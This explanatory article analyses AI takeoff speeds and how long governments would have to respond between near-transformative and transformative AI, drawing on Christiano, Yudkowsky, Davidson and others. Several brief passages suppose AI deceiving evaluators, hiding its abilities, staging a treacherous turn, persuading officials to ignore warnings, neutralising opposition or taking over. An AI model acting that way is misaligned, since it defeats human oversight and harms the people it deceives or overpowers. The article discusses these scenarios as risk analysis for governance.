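# How much time near-transformative AI would give governments to respond before transformative AI

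## What near-transformative AI is and why the time before transformative AI matters

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that causes a change in society comparable to the industrial revolution. Near-transformative AI falls short of that but can do a substantial share of cognitive work, or of AI research. If near-transformative AI appears first, governments could use the time before transformative AI to respond to systems that exist instead of to forecasts. How much they could do depends on how long that period lasts, how soon anyone in power notices that it has begun, and how long laws, agencies and treaties take to set up.

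Researchers usually approach the question through "takeoff", the rise of AI from roughly human-level to far beyond it, which they call fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* classes takeoff speed among the field's "strategic parameters", features of the world that largely determine what kind of problem AI governance is. It lists takeoff speed and early warning signs as technical parameters, and public opinion, state capacity and the effect of "warning shots" (visible incidents or demonstrations that show a danger before it reaches full scale) as governance parameters. The time available to governments depends partly on how AI develops and partly on how institutions behave, so it involves both kinds of parameter.

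### What counts as transformative

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. His short definition covers any AI that sets off a change at least as significant as the one that farming or industry once brought about. Because that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a longer definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

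- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

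Karnofsky meant the term to be less restrictive than "artificial general intelligence", a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. A system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up technological progress enough to qualify while lacking many human abilities. The change must still be far larger than what people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution", and Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress its size.

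Other writers define "transformative" differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) considers "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has, and grades it by breadth (how many parts of life it touches) and extremity (how large it is). "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI shifts the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's transformative AI is therefore the paper's radically transformative AI, and a change the size of electricity would not meet his definition. Someone who uses "transformative" in the electricity sense will date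 the end of any warning period much earlier than someone who uses it in Karnofsky's sense.

Maas's 2023 literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collects several more definitions, including software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth rate of the world economy. That would raise annual growth of about 3% to about 30%, so output would double in less than three years instead of 23. The review also points out that under any definition based on social impact, people may be able to tell that a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy, which makes the label a poor trigger for regulation. Karnofsky's longer definition only partly avoids this problem. Evaluators could in principle check its condition about jobs and wages when a system appears, but the other two conditions depend on what people later credit with causing the transformation.

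### Near-transformative AI, the interval and timelines

Near-transformative AI is defined by what a system can do, so a system can qualify before it has had any visible effect and without anyone noticing. The definition counts AI research separately from other cognitive work because AI that speeds up AI research could bring the next systems sooner. "Substantial" has no agreed threshold. Tom Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, measure the time from AI that could automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate 100%, and list the objection that 20% is arbitrary.

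The interval runs from the first near-transformative system to the first transformative one. It ends when the transformative system exists, which is before society changes. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, developers build a system, businesses then deploy it, and it changes how people work only "with time." The group adds that this delay may be short, because people adopt new technologies faster than they used to and because an AI agent that pursues its own goals would not have to wait for adoption. In a slide deck, Davidson similarly distinguishes capability takeoff (how fast AI's abilities grow) from impact takeoff (how fast its effects on the world grow). A government that tracks only employment or growth figures is tracking impact takeoff, and may learn late about capability takeoff.

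The interval is different from "timelines", which usually refers to the time from today until transformative AI. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years was about timelines and implies nothing about the interval. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, near-transformative systems could arrive in 2030 or in the spring of 2040. Governments would have ten years to respond to systems they can examine in the first case, but only months in the second, after more than a decade with only forecasts to rely on.

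The two quantities are probably still linked. The research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that takeoff is likely to be slower if it comes later. According to the note, a slower takeoff would give institutions more time between learning of a problem and needing a solution, and would make them more likely to have AI labour they can trust, or at least control, to help find that solution.

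### Why a slower takeoff would help

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), a short piece from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave an early answer to whether a long interval is desirable. They asked which speed of takeoff was more desirable, while other writers had mostly asked which was more likely. They measured takeoff from near human-level AI to either AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. They defined a fast takeoff as one that takes months, weeks or days, and a slow takeoff as one that takes years or decades. This span differs from the interval and may begin and end later, so their reasons apply to the interval better than their durations do.

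One reason is that safety researchers do not know what form advanced AI will take, so specific work today may not help. A slow takeoff would give them time to see what kind of system they were dealing with and aim their work at it, which might make the work "several times more valuable".

A second reason, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought perhaps more important, is that concern would spread far beyond specialists. People would see the problem as imminent, and public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then grow by a factor of hundreds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted that many people working at once for a short time achieve less than the same effort spread over years, where each result builds on the last, but they expected the quantity of work to outweigh this. They also noted that a slower takeoff leaves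 more time for work in sequence.

They also expected more actors to stay competitive in a slow takeoff, because commercial developers would probably license their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. They were undecided on whether such a "multipolar" world would be better overall. In the short term, it would stay closer to the existing balance of power. It would also be less vulnerable to any single failure, including a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well only until it is strong enough that it no longer has to.

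None of these multipliers comes from a model or from data, so "hundreds of times" is a guess about magnitude. The argument about public concern also depends on people seeing what is coming. A slow takeoff that nobody recognises would bring none of that extra work. Davidson similarly writes in his slides that a faster takeoff means fewer warning shots, which leads to fewer laboratories and governments getting involved and less consensus among those that do.

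Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that anyone with a chance to influence the speed of takeoff should generally push for a slow one. They also recommended that current safety research focus on fast takeoffs, because much less work would get done in those scenarios and each additional piece would count for more. These recommendations are compatible because a researcher choosing a technical problem can take the speed of takeoff as given and work where help is scarcest, while someone choosing a strategy has to consider that the strategy may change the speed.

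Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, and people in AI safety had argued against it for that reason. But they suggested that it might be the better path, because being hard to understand might also make it harder for such a system to improve itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

The advice to concentrate on fast takeoffs assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the first hours of work on a problem achieve more than later ones. If safety is so hard that a small effort achieves nothing, extra work in the neglected scenario could be wasted. A reader raised this under the post, and the reply was that it should change the advice only modestly, since no argument about how hard the problem will be is robust enough to rule out the easier cases.

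*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* revisits the question for timelines instead of takeoff speed. It estimates that the future, provided AI does not take over, is worth 30–50% more if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. On that estimate, a person should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. The note finds it plausible that experienced people who can start work now could do this, and it advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035. The percentages deserve little weight because they are based on two people's personal guesses, but the method improves on the 2014 rule by counting the value of success as well as the scarcity of the work.

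### The argument for waiting, in five premises

Cotton-Barratt and Ord were advising people who already worried about AI. A government that intends to wait for near-transformative systems and then respond needs more than a slow takeoff. It relies on all of the following:

1. Near-transformative systems come before transformative ones.
2. The interval between them is long.
3. People with the power to act recognise the near-transformative systems for what they are.
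4. Governments can act in the time that remains.
5. The options they need are still open when they act.

Each of these is open to doubt. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not claim that AI will pass through their levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without directly leading to any broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a sudden innovation could also bring radical change with no smaller changes beforehand to serve as a warning. Governments may also fail to act in time. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* describes a mismatch between regulatory processes that take years and the rapid change in its scenarios. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that the capacity to govern well takes a long time to build, so a government that waits for uncertainty to resolve may not have enough time left to prepare.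 If that work starts only when the risks and benefits are unmistakable, they expect that "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed".

Options may not stay open even if governments act quickly. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* observes that early changes brought by AI could affect who has power and what tools are available, and so how later changes play out. New tools could help a government respond, but a shift of power away from it could make responding harder.

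Waiting requires all five premises to hold, so moderate confidence in each gives low confidence in the whole. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. But a single figure hides the fact that what counts as a "long" interval depends on the response. An interval long enough for an emergency order may be far too short for a treaty.

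### The usable window

A simple subtraction makes the comparison for one response at a time. The recognition delay is the time from the existence of a near-transformative system to its recognition by people with the power to act. The closing date is the date after which a given response is no longer feasible, and it can fall before transformative AI arrives. The usable window runs from recognition to the closing date:

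*usable window = interval − recognition delay − time by which the option closes before transformative AI*

A response's lead time is the time from the decision to pursue it until it takes effect. The response is feasible if its lead time fits in the window.

In an invented example, the interval is 24 months, recognition takes 6, and the option closes 4 months before transformative AI. The window is then 24 − 6 − 4 = 14 months, which is long enough for an emergency order that needs 2 months but not for a treaty that needs 36. If the interval is halved to 12 months and nothing else changes, the window shrinks by 86% to 2 months, just long enough for the emergency order. The window shrinks by much more than half because the two deductions stay the same, so all 12 lost months come out of the window. With an interval of 10 months, there is no window.

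The deductions might not stay fixed, because faster progress could be easier to notice and so shorten the recognition delay. If both deductions halved along with the interval, the window would be 7 months instead of 2. The average window can also mislead. If the interval is equally likely to be 12 or 36 months, its average is still 24 months and the average window is still 14, but a response that needs 10 months has only a 50% chance of fitting within the window.

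A longer interval, earlier recognition, options that stay open longer, and shorter lead times would each help governments respond in time, but some would help more than others. With the same invented numbers, the first three change the window as follows.

| Change (in months) | Interval | Recognition delay | Option closes early by | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
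| Immediate recognition | 24 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| Option open until transformative AI arrives | 24 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Both of these | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Longer interval | 46 | 6 | 4 | 36 |

Even if governments recognized near-transformative AI immediately and the option stayed open until transformative AI arrived, they would gain only 10 months, and the treaty would still need 12 more. Fitting the treaty into the time available would require extending the interval to 46 months, keeping the option open well after transformative AI arrives, or doing enough of the negotiating and drafting beforehand to cut the lead time from 36 months to 14. Only the advance negotiating and drafting could still help if the interval were short, and even that would fail if transformative AI arrived with no near-transformative system before it, because the interval would then be zero.

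## Whether near-transformative systems would come first

AI safety researchers disagree about whether there would be any interval between near-transformative and transformative AI. Much of their debate starts from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He thought he and his opponents disagreed more about the world just before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than about the world after it. He expected weaker AI to have already changed that world radically, while his opponents expected weaker AI to matter little compared with superintelligence.

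### Christiano's argument and his test

The argument runs as follows:

1. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the very powerful one.
2. Many groups compete to build useful AI, so one of them will probably build the slightly worse version first.
3. The slightly worse version would be nearly as consequential, with almost the same effect on economic growth and on military strength.
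4. So the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI is already transforming.

Competition leaves companies few easy gains. If a small change would make a product ten times better, some company has probably already made it.

Christiano also proposed a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and over eight years before the first two-year doubling. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post that summarises the debate, gives the current doubling time as about 25 years, which is growth of nearly 3% a year. A four-year doubling needs an average of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be extremely fast by historical standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* uses the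 face of Mount Everest to illustrate how progress can be both continuous and very steep.

Passing the test would not guarantee four years of clear warning. Suppose world output grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 45% in four successive years. Output would double over that period (1.05 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.45 ≈ 2.01) and could double again in the fifth year without breaking Christiano's rule. But the first year would look like an ordinary boom, and by the fourth, growth would have passed 30%, the tenfold acceleration that some writers use to define transformative AI. Governments would get perhaps two years of unmistakable warning from growth figures, less the time statisticians need to publish them.

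Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten. Because that estimate concerns economic output, it differs from the chance that no near-transformative system comes first. AI that could do a large share of cognitive work might exist for some time without doubling output, if its developer kept it in-house or regulators kept it off the market.

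### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in a chat transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepts that something slightly worse nearly always comes first, but argues that this can be true without being useful to anyone. One hour before physicists at the University of Chicago had the first critical nuclear pile, one that could sustain a chain reaction, they had a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but these did not fly just slightly slower than the finished machine. Whatever happens with AI, he expects people to be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it.

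Yudkowsky mainly disputes the third step of Christiano's argument. In his view, a system that contains 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. He also argues that Bitcoin had no predecessor a year earlier that used all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions.

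He gives several reasons why a small difference in ability could make a large difference in effect. Some obstacles don't depend on ability. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval and manufacturing take up most of the time. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act. Developers might keep quiet about a system that was impressive enough to attract unwelcome attention but not powerful enough to justify it. AI might also improve AI, which could quickly take a system from one level of ability to the next.

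Most of these cases are consistent with the waiting strategy's first premise, that near-transformative systems would come first, but undermine its other premises. The almost-critical pile did come first, but only by an hour. An AI that conceals its abilities may already be near-transformative, in which case governments would have trouble recognizing it. The aircraft example does more to undermine the first premise, because a government that had decided to respond to the first aircraft that flew 80% as well as the Wrights' would have had nothing to respond to until the Wrights' own aircraft flew.

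Yudkowsky offers these cases as counterexamples to an inference, and they do show that a near-complete technology can have almost no effect, but not how often this happens or that AI will be such a case. He expects that it will be. In his main scenario, world growth stays at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

Both men then turned to evolution. Chimpanzees share most of the biological machinery of the human brain but have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten notes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly a quadrupling of neurons, but only the later step led to mathematics and spaceships. In a comparison it calls forced, the post also equates seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period with about one year of the history of AI since 1955.

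Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. A small change could therefore unlock unused abilities, much as a company that had forgotten to set up a sales department would sell much more once it had one. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should miss fewer such gains. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small design change can produce very general ability, and that AI researchers could come across such a change.

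Christiano's answer is convincing for abilities that developers measure and sell, such as writing software, but less convincing for abilities that few developers aim at, such as deceiving an evaluator. Those abilities could go unused and then appear suddenly, for the same reason that human technology did.

### How often technology jumps

Each side can produce more analogies, so a count of cases would help. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), a study for the research project AI Impacts, attempted one. It covered 37 trends, including the size of ships, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives relative to their weight. Grace measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. For ten of the jumps, the answer was more than a century.

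Large jumps therefore happen, but the study cannot be used to estimate the odds of one in AI. It deliberately included trends that people suspected of containing jumps, so the share of its trends with a jump is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a message across the Atlantic from days to minutes, but anyone who knew the telegraph on land could have predicted that.

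Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic of the ten, but AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* questions what they imply for AI. A nuclear explosion is a runaway chain reaction, but older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The jump came from the switch from chemical to nuclear energy, which are released on very different scales with nothing in between in nature. The post finds no obvious equivalent in AI. If that is right, the Chicago pile shows how short a warning can be, but anyone who expects AI to follow the same pattern still has to identify a similar gap in AI.

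*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, offers some candidates. It separates a sudden jump in ability from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, because either could occur without the other. Yudkowsky expects both, while Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. A jump could come from three sources:

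- **Missing gears.** The last component makes the rest of the system work. A computer copy of a human brain that was 99% complete would presumably have nothing like 99% of a person's abilities.
- **Few remaining breakthroughs.** If only one or two major ideas separate current AI from human-level AI, each could account for a large share of the distance.
- **Hardware.** A system with slightly too little computing power might be much less capable than one with enough.

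Which of these applies depends on how developers reach transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a dispute over whether developers can reach human-level AI by enlarging current systems. Performance has improved regularly with computing power and data over several orders of magnitude, so if enlargement is enough, a somewhat smaller system should usually be somewhat less capable. If current designs lack something essential, as critics argue, the missing-gears case becomes more plausible. People often cite the critics as a reason to expect more time, and the critics may be right that transformative AI is further off, but a late breakthrough could also leave a shorter interval between near-transformative and transformative AI.

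History also suggests a middle position. In a post on patterns in major technologies, AI Impacts observes that the first version almost always has very low practical value but improves rapidly, and that lesser-known advances tend to come before the famous ones. AI Impacts had not rigorously checked how broadly these patterns hold. If AI followed them, specialists could point to early systems as evidence of progress, but most governments would see those systems as curiosities, and useful ones would follow soon afterwards.

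### Whether output is the right yardstick

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to using economic growth to judge any of this. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters instead. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return. But the two may require different capabilities, and may take different amounts of time to happen once AI has those capabilities, so they may not happen at the same time. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return could well come years before growth picks up, though it could also come years later.

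Several of his scenarios depend on cost. To automate much of the economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers, and companies have to build factories, test products and displace established competitors. But a single very capable system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day. An AI with harmful aims might need to do even less, perhaps only persuade those in power to keep ignoring the people warning about it. Growth could also stay low because rival states hoarded their best systems instead of selling access.

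Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. Christiano disputed this in the comments, pointing out that Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. He thought anyone with the data could have seen the economic signs. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought, but still considered a gap between growth and the point of no return plausible.

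He also describes one scenario in which the output test gives a false alarm and one in which it gives false comfort. In the first, weaker AI is profitable, everyone is worried about it, and there are plenty of warning shots. But new technology takes years to spread, so growth goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. The test indicates a fast takeoff even though people had ample notice. In the second, a government pools its country's computing centres with a leading company and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition. Because it is expensive, the economy still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, and the test indicates a slow takeoff after the chance to respond has gone.

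Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff by whether there are warning shots, how diverse the AI systems are, how aware people are of the risk, how widely capabilities have spread among projects and how strange the world has become. He admits that these are much harder to measure than output. His objection is another reason not to rely on growth figures to detect near-transformative systems, though it does not make those systems any less likely to come first.

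### Smooth and abrupt progress in 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks measure ability more directly, and recent ones fit both Christiano's picture and Yudkowsky's. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI (2026) reported that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Scores rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Nothing in these scores looks like a leap from almost-critical to critical.

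Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve completely, followed a very different curve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported a best score of 0.5% among leading models when the benchmark was released in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score is from the standard harness, the software the foundation uses to connect models to the test when it compares them like for like.

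Christiano could point out that a worse version did come first, and Yudkowsky that the system with about half of Astra's score appeared only six weeks before Astra. Astra also scored 37 points higher, at 99.9%, on the same day with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. This gain came from the software around the model, so a government that watched only for new models would have missed it.

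The two curves can coexist partly because averaging dilutes jumps on single tests. In a simple average of 40 tests, a 60-point jump on one test raises the average by 1.5 points. Epoch's index is more complicated than a simple average, but it too can rise steadily while individual abilities improve suddenly.

Another reason is that many tasks require a model to get every step right. In a hypothetical ten-step task with the same chance of success at each step, a model that gets each step right 59% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time (0.59^10). At 89% per step it completes the task 31% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. A substantial but unremarkable improvement per step therefore raises the completion rate from almost zero to more than half. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly turned out to improve smoothly when researchers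 measured the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong.

That finding is only partly reassuring, because it often matters whether a system completes the task. Few employers would use a system that finishes a job one time in 200. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Although the rate of growth stays the same, the rise from 5 to 15 would lead only to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society.

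The ARC-AGI-3 result is also weaker evidence of abrupt progress than it looks. Its designers wanted a test that current models would fail, so a steep climb from near zero is less surprising. Scores on either measure mostly describe systems that their developers have chosen to show to outsiders, and Sarma and colleagues note that rapid gains could occur inside laboratories before much deployment. The evidence so far makes it likely that somewhat weaker general systems will come before transformative ones, but it gives much less assurance about any particular ability, such as carrying out AI research unaided.

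### When the precursor is in a different field

AI could transform different parts of life at different times, so it matters which abilities come first. Forethought describes three possible orders. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement, and extremely advanced systems appear in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents spread through many industries and speed up research before any such explosion. On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it can carry out large tasks by itself.

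Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention. Large discontinuities are rare in technology, and today's systems already seem close to the kind that could drive other transformations. This broadly supports the first premise, since something very consequential would probably happen before the most advanced AI arrived. But the experience might not prepare governments for that AI. A government on the epistemics-first path could spend years learning to deal with AI that misleads voters, yet learn little about supervising AI that conducts its own research. On the economic path, it would gain more relevant experience, because companies and regulators would have to work out how to handle autonomous agents. But it would also have to deal with mass redundancies, and Forethought thinks it is unclear which AI issues would get the most attention.

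The same problem arises within Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which very different systems could meet. Widespread automation of office work would be a good warning of AI that can take over most jobs, but a poor warning of a surveillance system that kept one government permanently in power, which might need only a few of the same abilities. Even a precursor in the right field helps only if people agree on what they are seeing, and the "no fire alarm" argument gives reason to doubt that they would. A government relying on precursors would have to choose one for each kind of transformation it worries about, and some kinds may not have one.

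## How the length of the interval is estimated

If a near-transformative system comes first, the length of the interval depends on how much harder a transformative system is to build and how quickly developers make up the difference. Davidson calculated the interval this way in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He measured difficulty in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a system, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train an equally capable system, developers' effective compute doubles even if they buy no new chips.

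### Gap divided by speed

Let G be the gap, meaning how many times more effective compute developers need for the transformative system than for the near-transformative one. Let g be the factor by which effective compute in the largest training run grows each year. After t years it has grown by a factor of g^t, so developers cross the gap when g^t = G. Taking logarithms gives

*years = ln G / ln g*

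Davidson's best guess was a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute, though he thought anything from about 10-fold to about 100-million-fold was plausible. If effective compute grows fivefold each year, a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years to cross (ln 10,000 ÷ ln 5). At tenfold growth it takes 4 years, and at hundredfold growth 2 years.

| Gap | Years at 5x a year | Years at 10x a year | Years at 100x a year |
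|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 million | 11.4 | 8 | 4 |

Researchers usually measure the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because at a constant growth rate, the time needed to close it depends on how many there are. A gap of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, so tenfold annual growth closes it in four years. A gap of 100 is a hundred times smaller but still takes half as long, or two years.

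Effective compute grows because developers spend more on computation, each dollar buys more of it, and better algorithms use it more efficiently. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson estimated that over the previous decade these had contributed about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which add up to tenfold growth a year. He expected spending to grow more slowly during the interval, at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, as developers reached the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply. But he expected the other two contributions to double because AI would be helping with the research. The total would be 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, or about twentyfold growth a year, and a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude would take a little under three years to cross. His aggressive case assumed a gap of one order of magnitude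 and growth of two orders of magnitude a year, which gave six months. His conservative case assumed a gap of eight orders of magnitude and growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which gave 16 years.

### From 20%-AI to 100%-AI

Davidson's interval runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value (20%-AI), to AI that could readily automate all of them (100%-AI). "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy of the AI for every worker it would replace.

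He chose 20% because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, while AI that could automate 50% might already be transformative. Workers received roughly half of world output, which was about $100 trillion a year, so 20%-AI could add about $10 trillion a year if businesses used it wherever it was profitable.

These markers do not quite match the start and end of the interval. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI that can do the work behind more than half of world wages is already transformative, so the interval could end well before 100%-AI. Suppose each order of magnitude of effective compute added the same share of tasks. Going from 20% to 50% would then require 1.5 orders of magnitude, three-eighths of Davidson's gap. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, this would take 18 months, compared with four years for the full gap.

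The interval could also start earlier than 20%-AI, because AI that can do a substantial share of AI research is near-transformative too. Davidson expected AI to be able to do 20% of AI research tasks before it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. His median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% was five years for research tasks and three years for the whole economy.

### Davidson's 2023 odds

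Davidson reached his estimate of three years in several steps. He started with a simple model in which people kept investing but AI didn't help. Effective compute grew by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so a gap of four orders of magnitude took eight years to cross. A fuller simulation, with more of the obstacles to turning money into progress, raised this to 12 years. When he let AI automate part of the research and of the economy, the time fell to five years.

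He then ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The median interval fell to about three years, partly because a very wide gap is impossible in runs where 100%-AI is easy to train, and partly because in some runs AI research was assumed to be easier to automate than other work. The interval was shorter than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and longer than 12.5 years in another 10%.

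Finally, he adjusted the results by judgement to allow for sudden jumps that the simulation could not represent and for delays in training and deploying systems. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, he gave about a 10% chance that the step from 20%-AI to 100%-AI would take less than three months. He gave about 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. He warned that new arguments could easily change these odds.

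They depend heavily on how hard 100%-AI is to train. Davidson's median was 10^36 floating-point operations (the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer) with the algorithms of 2020. He also gave odds for a median 100,000 times lower:

| Time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI | Chance if the median requirement is 10^36 | Chance if it is 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
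| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If training 100%-AI takes less compute, the interval is shorter for two reasons. If 100%-AI needs only a thousand times more compute than today's largest training run, the gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI can be at most a factor of a thousand. Developers would also probably reach 20%-AI while their largest runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of the gap by using a larger share. Going from 1% of the world's chips to 30%, for example, would give them 30 times as much compute without any new technology. A government that expects transformative AI soon should therefore also expect a shorter interval.

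The relationship reverses if the difficulty of 100%-AI stays fixed. A wider gap then means that 20%-AI is easier to develop, so it arrives and starts helping with research sooner. In Davidson's simulation, making 20%-AI harder to develop shortened the interval by two years but delayed 100%-AI by three. Transformative AI can therefore arrive early even if the interval is long.

The simulation leaves out some things that matter to governments. It treats computation and algorithms as the only inputs to AI, ignoring data. It can estimate when AI could automate 30% of research and development, but not when AI will become better than people at deception or persuasion, which may matter more for when governments lose options. Its results vary a great deal with inputs that are hard to measure. According to a comment under *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)*, full automation came in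 2027 with the simulation's aggressive settings and in 2040 with its best-guess settings, even though both used the same assumption about how well many researchers can work in parallel.

### Reasons for a narrow or a wide gap

Nobody has trained a 20%-AI and a 100%-AI and compared the computation each required, so Davidson had to estimate the gap from indirect evidence, including a comparison of human and chimpanzee brains. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human cognitive work even after evolution had shaped them for it, then tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to go from 20% to 100%. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so tripling the size takes about ten times the computation (3 × 3 = 9).

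The way people organise work also suggests a narrow gap. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and businesses often need decades to rearrange them so that a machine can take over some of them. If AI improves too quickly for that, a system that can do 20% of the work without any rearrangement may already be close to one that can do all of it.

On the other hand, AI might do 20% of cognitive work by using advantages that don't help with the rest, such as speed, memory and huge amounts of data. Davidson's precedent is farming, which employed most people in 1700. Machines may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, using methods that brought nobody close to automating the rest. He also observed that language models seemed likely to need about 10,000 times more training computation to master some benchmarks than others, and the economy's tasks are more varied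 than those benchmarks.

Davidson pointed out that the argument from brain size treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI's abilities are very uneven. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still lists the difference between clean tasks and messy real-world work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI. The best attempts to measure this difference are odd experiments, including simulated vending machines and a real café and shop with AI managers. The unevenness of AI's abilities makes a wide gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI more likely. It matters less for AI that transforms the world through research alone, because such a system could leave people many of the tasks that are hardest for AI.

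### What has changed since 2023

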